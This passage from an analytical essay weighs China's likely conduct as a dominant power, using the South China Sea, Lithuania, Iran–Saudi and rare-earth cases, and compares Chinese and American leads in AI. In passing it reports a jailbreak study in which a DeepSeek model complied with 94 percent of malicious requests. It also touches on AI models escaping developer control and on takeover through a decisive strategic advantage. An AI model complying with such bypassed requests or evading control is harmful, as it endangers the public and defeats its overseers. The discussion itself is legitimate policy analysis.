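AI complicates Johnston's scheme because it falls under several of his orders at once. China could sell AI to everyone under ordinary trade rules and use the same systems to change the information order. His approach also measures support for existing rules, and AI has few. The best available substitute is to look at how China has treated its other principles when it was the stronger party.

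### The South China Sea ruling, 2016

The relevant principle is the peaceful settlement of disputes under international law. On 12 July 2016, a five-member tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled for the Philippines on nearly every point. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. It did not decide who owns the islands. By then China had built about 1,300 hectares of artificial land on seven reefs.

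China took no part in the case and calls the ruling null and void. It argues that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. It also says the Philippines had promised to negotiate. These were serious legal arguments, but the convention, which China ratified in 1996, lets a tribunal decide disputes about its own jurisdiction, and this tribunal had already considered China's arguments.

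Klaus Heinrich Raditio, who teaches Chinese politics in Jakarta, thinks China's principles are a problem as well as its conduct. In a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, he examined the Chinese white paper on the "community of shared future". He found that it upholds international law and the equality of nations, yet promotes dialogue and consultation as the only way to resolve disputes. A court can treat large and small states alike, but China prefers to negotiate with the other claimants one at a time, so each small state faces a neighbour with a much bigger navy and economy.

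The word "only" is slightly too strong, because Beijing defends binding judgments in trade disputes. But Raditio is right about territory, and his argument explains why China can sincerely favour dialogue and still get its way. In a longer version for E-International Relations, he also notes that China says no civilization is superior to another but claims the sea has been Chinese since "time immemorial". He thinks that claim implies that an older civilization has better rights.

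Raditio credits China with the Jakarta–Bandung railway, which cut a three-hour journey to 40 minutes, and wants to see whether it keeps its promises on debt and technology transfer. Other great powers have also rejected rulings, as the United States did when Nicaragua won at the International Court of Justice in 1986. This makes China's conduct less unusual, but it doesn't help a country that relied on the principle.

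Kang and colleagues emphasise that the claim is old. The line first appeared on an official map in 1948, with 11 dashes, and Beijing later removed two, apparently as a gesture to North Vietnam. The bases on the reefs, however, are new. Kang and colleagues think China may still compromise on managing the sea.

### Lithuania, 2021

The Global Security Initiative opposes unilateral sanctions, and the vision behind it treats all states as equals whatever their size. China's dispute with Lithuania, whose economy was less than 1/250 the size of China's, tested both principles. In November 2021 Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, where most countries allow only "Taipei". China downgraded diplomatic relations within days. In early December Lithuanian exporters found that their country had disappeared from China's customs system. The European Commission later reported,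 using Chinese figures, that Lithuanian exports to China fell by 80 percent in the first ten months of 2022.

China sold Lithuania far more than it bought, and only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports went there, so the more important pressure was indirect. The European Union complained that China was also blocking goods from other EU countries if they contained Lithuanian parts, which gave German manufacturers a reason to drop their Lithuanian suppliers. The EU took the matter to the World Trade Organization in January 2022, suspended the case two years later and let it lapse in 2025.

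China says Lithuania broke the promise on Taiwan it had made when the two countries established relations in 1991. China denied telling multinational companies to avoid Lithuanian goods, and it never announced any sanctions. The denial made the measures harder to challenge and let China keep opposing sanctions in principle.

Kang and colleagues could fairly reply that the Lithuania dispute was about Taiwan, the oldest item on their list, and that Beijing had no interest in how Lithuania governed itself. But the dispute shows that China will pursue an old aim far from home. Chan describes a similar method in Panama. After American pressure led to a Hong Kong company being removed from two ports, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the European shipping firms that had temporarily taken over.

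Lithuania was able to keep the office open even when the pressure was greatest because it sold little to China and belonged to the EU and NATO.

### Riyadh and Tehran, 2023

Saudi Arabia and Iran's agreement of 10 March 2023 was a test of whether China would use its influence to settle disputes peacefully through dialogue. The two countries had cut diplomatic relations in January 2016. After five days of talks in Beijing, they agreed to reopen their embassies within two months and to respect each other's sovereignty. Iran reopened its embassy in Riyadh that June.

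China had leverage over Iran, one of the two parties, because it bought roughly nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports. There is no public evidence that it threatened to use this leverage. Its Foreign Ministry said that China had no selfish motive in the Middle East and did not intend to fill any "vacuum" there. The claim to have no selfish motive is hard to believe, since China imports so much of the region's oil, but both parties shared its interest in calm shipping lanes.

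Of the four results, this one best supports China's account of itself, but it was also the easiest test. No Chinese claim was at stake, Iraq had done much of the earlier work, and the agreement did not oblige China to act if either side broke it. According to the Hoover Institution's *China, The US, And The Contest For The Indo-Pacific* (2026), Isaac Kardon, a scholar of Chinese maritime strategy, has called China "hyper-sovereigntist", meaning that it opposes conflict in principle but does almost nothing to prevent it. A state like that would do little to protect other countries, but it would not necessarily be a danger to them.

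### Rare earths, 2025

China objects to export controls that preserve a lead, and rare earths were the obvious case in which to apply that objection to its own policy. These metals go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles and robots. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet metals and made 94 percent of the most common type of high-strength magnet.

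On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets made from them, to any country. Its magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan stopped some production lines.

On 9 October China added five more metals to its export controls and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would decide case by case on uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. After Xi met Trump on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April ones.

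China's commerce ministry said the export controls were lawful, covered goods with military uses and were not a ban. It also blamed the United States, which had extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries at the end of September. This is a reasonable defence of the controls on the United States, because each side was responding to the other. It does not justify applying them to Indian or European companies, which had imposed no restrictions on China but still had to explain to Chinese officials what they wanted the magnets for.

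Of the four cases, this one most resembles a commanding lead in AI. China controlled something that nobody else could quickly replace, and it wrote rules that applied to factories in other countries. It then gave up the broadest of those rules in a bargain with the one government that could hurt it in return. Beijing wanted relief from American pressure and did not ask anyone to accept its leadership or values. This fits the limited aims that Kang and colleagues describe, though it may not have reassured buyers waiting for magnets.

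### Do aims grow with power?

All this evidence comes from a China that faced a stronger rival, the United States. That rival was a factor even in the four cases, since the Philippines is an American ally, Lithuania belongs to NATO and Washington could answer the rare-earth controls with its own. China Leadership Monitor explains Chinese patience by the risk that a declining America could still lash out. That explanation would no longer apply if China had nothing to fear from America.

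China's conduct could change a great deal even if its aims did not. Suppose China values an end to American patrols in the South China Sea at 4 units, but would lose 7 by trying to stop them by force because the United States could fight back. It would leave the patrols alone. If a lead in AI cut that loss to 2, China would act, with the same aims as before. So China's neighbours could be right to worry even if Kang and colleagues are right about its aims.

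China's aims might also grow, because power gives a state more to protect. The United States had a small navy and hardly any overseas territory in 1880, but by the end of 1898 it had annexed Hawaii and was taking the Philippines from Spain. This expansion didn't require a master plan. If hospitals and power grids in 50 countries ran on Chinese AI, Beijing would have new reasons to care about those countries' politics. China's Global Security Initiative defines security so broadly that almost any of these reasons would count as a security concern.

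One argument that China does not seek hegemony is that its territorial claims stayed nearly the same while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Roy finds a few new claims, notably in Bhutan, but calls the increase modest. China has also opened no formal overseas military base since the one in Djibouti in 2017, even though its trade and investments now reach almost everywhere. A state can also want less as it becomes safer. Much of what China does near its coast is meant to keep American forces away, and it would have less reason to do this if it no longer feared them.

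That last argument applies to what China does out of fear, but not to its other goals. China wants Taiwan because it regards the island as Chinese, as Kang and colleagues themselves insist, so a safer China would want it just as much.

Imperial history offers the only example of a China that no neighbour could match, and the evidence from it is mixed. Kang has shown that such a China mostly left Korea and Vietnam to govern themselves. But the Foreign Affairs essay recounts how the Qing conquered former Ming tributaries in the northwest and Central Asia, turned them into provinces and took over Tibet in 1720. The authors treat Xinjiang and Tibet as old claims, which shows that China's aims today are inherited, but these places became claims because a dominant China expanded.

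It is uncertain whether China could ever be so unopposed again. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum argues in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* that if the American security order in East Asia ended, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would probably build nuclear weapons rather than accept Chinese supremacy. Those weapons would limit what China could do to them, whatever its intentions. But building them would take time, and a China far ahead in AI might notice the effort and try to stop it.

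## Would a Chinese lead in AI be worse than an American one?

A Chinese lead would probably be worse for political freedom than an American one. For AI safety and the risk of war, the size of the lead matters more than which country has it. Most Western writers on advanced AI would prefer an American lead, but they disagree about how much worse a Chinese one would be. Few of them consider how China says it would treat other countries.

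### The case for an American win

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American victory in the AI race. He starts with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army, the world's fourth largest, in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear weapons by locating its submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones behind its lines.

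Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries and rule permanently at home. Robot police would never refuse an order, and AI could test every citizen for disloyalty. He wants to protect free societies because they can notice and correct their mistakes, not because he claims to know which values are right.

His plan is for a group of democracies to get about two years ahead and spend part of that time on safety. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept American-led rules to limit the technology's spread. This arrangement would itself be hegemony in the wider sense, because it would combine overwhelming power with inducements to consent.

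Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, authoritarian governments shape the rules and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. *2028* warns in its introduction that China might overtake America, but Chinese models are still a few months behind in the second scenario. China gains ground by adopting AI faster, hacking more effectively and selling cheap data centres to the Global South. The paper therefore argues against near-parity, and readers have to infer how much worse a real Chinese lead would be.

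Anthropic asks Washington to tighten controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from extracting the capabilities of American models, and promote American AI abroad. Each measure would help Anthropic by weakening its competitors or enlarging its market. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that soon after publishing his essays he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

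These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't refute them. Nvidia sells the chips, and its view that export controls are "misguided" suits its business equally well. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the more serious objection that strict controls encourage rivals to develop technology that may end up better than America's. Anthropic responds by estimating that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. If those figures are right, China's own chips are not close to replacing American ones.

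The paper annoyed readers in both countries. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complains that the company should have called for dialogue. Anthropic does support safety talks, but thinks they would go best if America were far ahead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. That is a little harsh, because the paper does briefly discuss the objection about Chinese chips.

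### Could either country get far enough ahead?

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that a lead large enough for hegemony is unlikely, because it would need a breakthrough that rivals can't copy, and Chinese laboratories usually follow American ones within months. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. He expects values to spread through the products people use and the rules that rival powers gradually agree on. He worries most that cheap authoritarian AI will outsell slightly better American systems that do little for democracy.

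Measurements from late 2026 support him on the size of the gap. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one, which is closer to Anthropic's second scenario than to its first, though Anthropic's forecast was for 2028 and assumed new policies. Aschenbrenner was right that China could become competitive, though at the time he rated its models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. He also expected an all-out Chinese push for AGI. That would require the government to centralise computing power, and Transformer finds no concerted effort to do so.

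Drexel also relies on growing doubt among researchers about a "takeoff", in which AI improves itself faster than people could improve it. This argument has weakened, because AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Anthropic reports that AI models increasingly do AI research.

A takeoff would also make a three-month lag matter more. Suppose the leader gains 1 unit of capability a month, so a follower three months behind is 3 units short. If AI research then raises the leader's pace to 10 units a month, the leader will be 30 units ahead when the follower reaches the same turning point three months later. The lag is still three months, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. For this reason, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. The follower could close some of the gap by stealing or copying the leader's models,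 which is why he worries so much about security at American laboratories.

The leading country in AI could therefore still become a hegemon, even if its rival has followed at a steady lag so far. The United States is currently better placed to benefit from a takeoff, and China would have to overtake it beforehand to gain the same advantage.

### Whom would China repress?

Writers who warn about Chinese repression often worry about different victims. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, distinguishes three fears. China might overthrow Western governments, it might gain so much prestige that other countries copy its system, or its government might become too strong for anyone to overthrow. The post argues that Americans usually mean the first but have the least evidence for it.

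Some of the post's own evidence is poor. It claims that China has never attacked a country it did not border, but a commenter pointed out that a Ming fleet had invaded Sri Lanka. Another observed that a state could conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour at a time. A third raised a more plausible danger, that dictatorships friendly to China would get advanced surveillance first. This is easy to imagine because China already exports surveillance technology, and it would not require an invasion.

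The strongest evidence of repression comes from inside China. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. It argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that AI could end this need.

Some writers draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) thinks that if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controlled the future and nobody could overthrow it, it might tolerate more protest and dissent because it would have less to fear. Scott Alexander makes the same argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. In his view, Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled superintelligence.

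A government that represses people out of fear may relax once it is secure, but governments also censor people to shape what they believe. OscarD admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when they were secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. He still expects fairly high average welfare, partly because advanced AI could help a planned economy avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward.

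His method also gives little weight to minorities. He thinks the party might assimilate them brutally, but argues that their suffering would hardly affect the total in a future with trillions of people. He acknowledges that the prospect looks much worse to anyone who values rights or diversity for their own sake.

The American side of the comparison is uncertain too. Kevin Xia, commenting on the essay, asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy once it had AGI. A LessWrong commenter called sanyer raised the same problem in reply to Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025) ("USG" is the US government). Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and the voters. OscarD replied to Xia that a democracy that might decay is still better than an existing autocracy.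 That is reasonable, but the possibility of decay makes the difference between the two countries smaller than Aschenbrenner suggests.

### Who would be more careful?

Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When testers in an American government study used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences mostly concern misuse, and a model that refuses malicious requests could still escape its developer's control.

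OscarD thinks fewer people in China than in the West understand the risk of losing control of AI. Jackson Wagner, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, asked where the Chinese equivalents of Western safety institutes were. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a May 2024 report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. The party's leaders have since become more explicit about the risk. In 2026 Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, and the party journal Qiushi published a warning that AI might threaten human survival.

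A dictatorship may even have a special reason for caution. Another commenter on Tomás B.'s post argued that autocrats fear any rival and would see a superintelligence as one. But Erich Grunewald noted there that a secretive government is more likely to hide accidents that other countries need to know about, citing the party's suppression of information about Covid's origins. This argument seems stronger than the one about the number of safety papers, because officials who fear punishment may also hide bad news from their own leaders.

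The size of the lead could matter more than all of this. OscarD expects a Chinese lead to be narrow, because China would have to come from behind, and he thinks both countries would then rush. A country one year ahead can more easily pause for three months than a country one month ahead. This is a good argument against a slight Chinese lead, but it does not apply to an AI-dominant China, which would have plenty of time.

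Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety and that two years might be enough. By that standard, America's present lead of three months is far too short. If both governments used their time equally well, a Chinese lead of two years would be safer than an American lead of two months.

### Does trying to win make war more likely?

If a lead would let one country disarm the other, the country behind has a reason to attack before that happens. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for first strikes at the beginning, but hopes that a clear American lead would persuade China to negotiate. OscarD is less sure, because a country far behind might either accept defeat or become desperate. Neither explains why the United States would react more calmly than China in the same position.

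Much depends on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If James Fearon is right that it couldn't, the leading country gains less and its rival has less reason to panic.

Transformer adds that talk of a race can itself do harm. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

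Someone can therefore prefer an American lead and still oppose a race to secure it, as Arepo, a commenter on OscarD's essay, pointed out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future under American leadership is worth 100, one under Chinese leadership is worth 60, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Without a race, each country has an even chance of leading and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so the expected value is 72. Racing raises America's chance of leading to 80 percent but doubles the risk of catastrophe, so the expected value rises only slightly, to 73.6. If the Chinese future were worth 90, racing would lower the expected value from 85.5 to 78.4.

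The important question is therefore how much worse a Chinese lead would be. Aschenbrenner never estimates this, although his policy depends on it.

### Would moral progress stop?

OscarD prefers an American lead mainly because a Chinese-led future might be pleasant but far from the best possible. He thinks the greatest improvements will come from moral ideas that seem strange today, as the abolition of slavery once did, and that a pluralistic society is more likely to find them. He argues that most recent moral progress began in the West, and that Westerners seem more likely to extend moral concern to animals and perhaps to digital minds.

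Some of this reasoning is circular. He notes that the philosophies he agrees with, such as utilitarianism, are more common in the West, which is where he learned them. When a commenter asked about Chinese philosophy, he conceded that his view of it was "vibes-based". Joseph Chu mentioned Mohism, a Chinese school that judged actions by their benefit to everyone more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians.

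Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that the West also has more believers in eternal punishment, an idea that could do terrible harm if someone had the power to carry it out. He was torn, but thought he might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future. David Althaus replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, in which 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Althaus warned that online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, and Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully.

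Public opinion may also matter little if a few leaders controlled everything. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the leaders' own values would then count most, especially how they made decisions. OscarD's comparison with Taiwan is more useful than the surveys. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture but is far more liberal, so the problem he describes comes from the party's system of government rather than Chinese culture.

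A LessWrong commenter called Ben, who preferred American values to Chinese ones, raised the different objection that Americans regard their values as true for everybody. A Chinese government that thought its values suited only China might leave other societies alone, and several societies making their own mistakes might learn more than a single society improved by force.

### How long would it last?

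These differences would matter far more if the winner of the AI race could never be overtaken. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide such an advantage and would let a dictator remove almost every threat that regimes have historically faced, including coups, revolts and foreign enemies.

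The commenter titotal found OscarD's picture too static, because the outlook of China's leaders has changed several times in the past century. OscarD answered that superintelligence could preserve its owner's values unless the owner deliberately chose openness. Both may be right, since the changes in China mostly followed failures or leaders' deaths, and an AI that prevented failures and prolonged leaders' lives would remove these usual causes of change.

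Other LessWrong writers doubt that any government would stay in charge. Vladimir Nesov expects roughly the same range of outcomes whoever starts the takeoff, because nobody yet knows how to control the result. If he is right, the choice between Washington and Beijing matters very little. The comparison matters most if people can control superintelligence and nobody can take it from whoever has it first. Aschenbrenner and OscarD both take that combination seriously, but neither shows that it is likely.

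### What the Chinese sources would add

None of these writers uses Zhao's tianxia system, the Global Security Initiative or the "community with a shared future" to work out what China might do. Anthropic cites Chinese executives on the shortage of chips and discusses the "AI plus" plan, but not China's ideas of world order. Tomás B. raises the good question of what AI aligned with Confucianism would mean for a foreigner, but those who replied say little about what Chinese thinkers have written on it.

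The omission leads to at least one plain error. Aschenbrenner writes, without citing a text, that the Chinese government "explicitly seeks a China-centric world order". But the official texts promise sovereign equality and an order without hegemony. Analysts such as Tobin have inferred a China-centred aim from them, and other scholars dispute that inference.

*China Derangement Syndrome* makes the opposite mistake by relying on Henry Kissinger's judgement that China "does not proselytize" and doesn't consider its institutions relevant to other countries. Xi defends each country's right to choose its own path, which partly supports Kissinger's view, but the June 2026 white paper also presents Chinese modernization as a model for humanity.

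Aschenbrenner and OscarD both discuss a future in which one government controls nearly everything. The hegemony that Rolland pieced together from Chinese sources is looser, and a democracy under it might keep its elections and moral debates. OscarD's fear of lost pluralism would then apply mainly to China itself. But a dissident in a dictatorship friendly to China might be no safer than one in Xinjiang.

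The sources would also allow a fairer comparison from the perspective of people outside both countries. Indonesia could depend on an American supplier as easily as on a Chinese one. In Anthropic's preferred future, Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies, so Indonesia would lose its alternative supplier, and with it most of its power to bargain with Washington.
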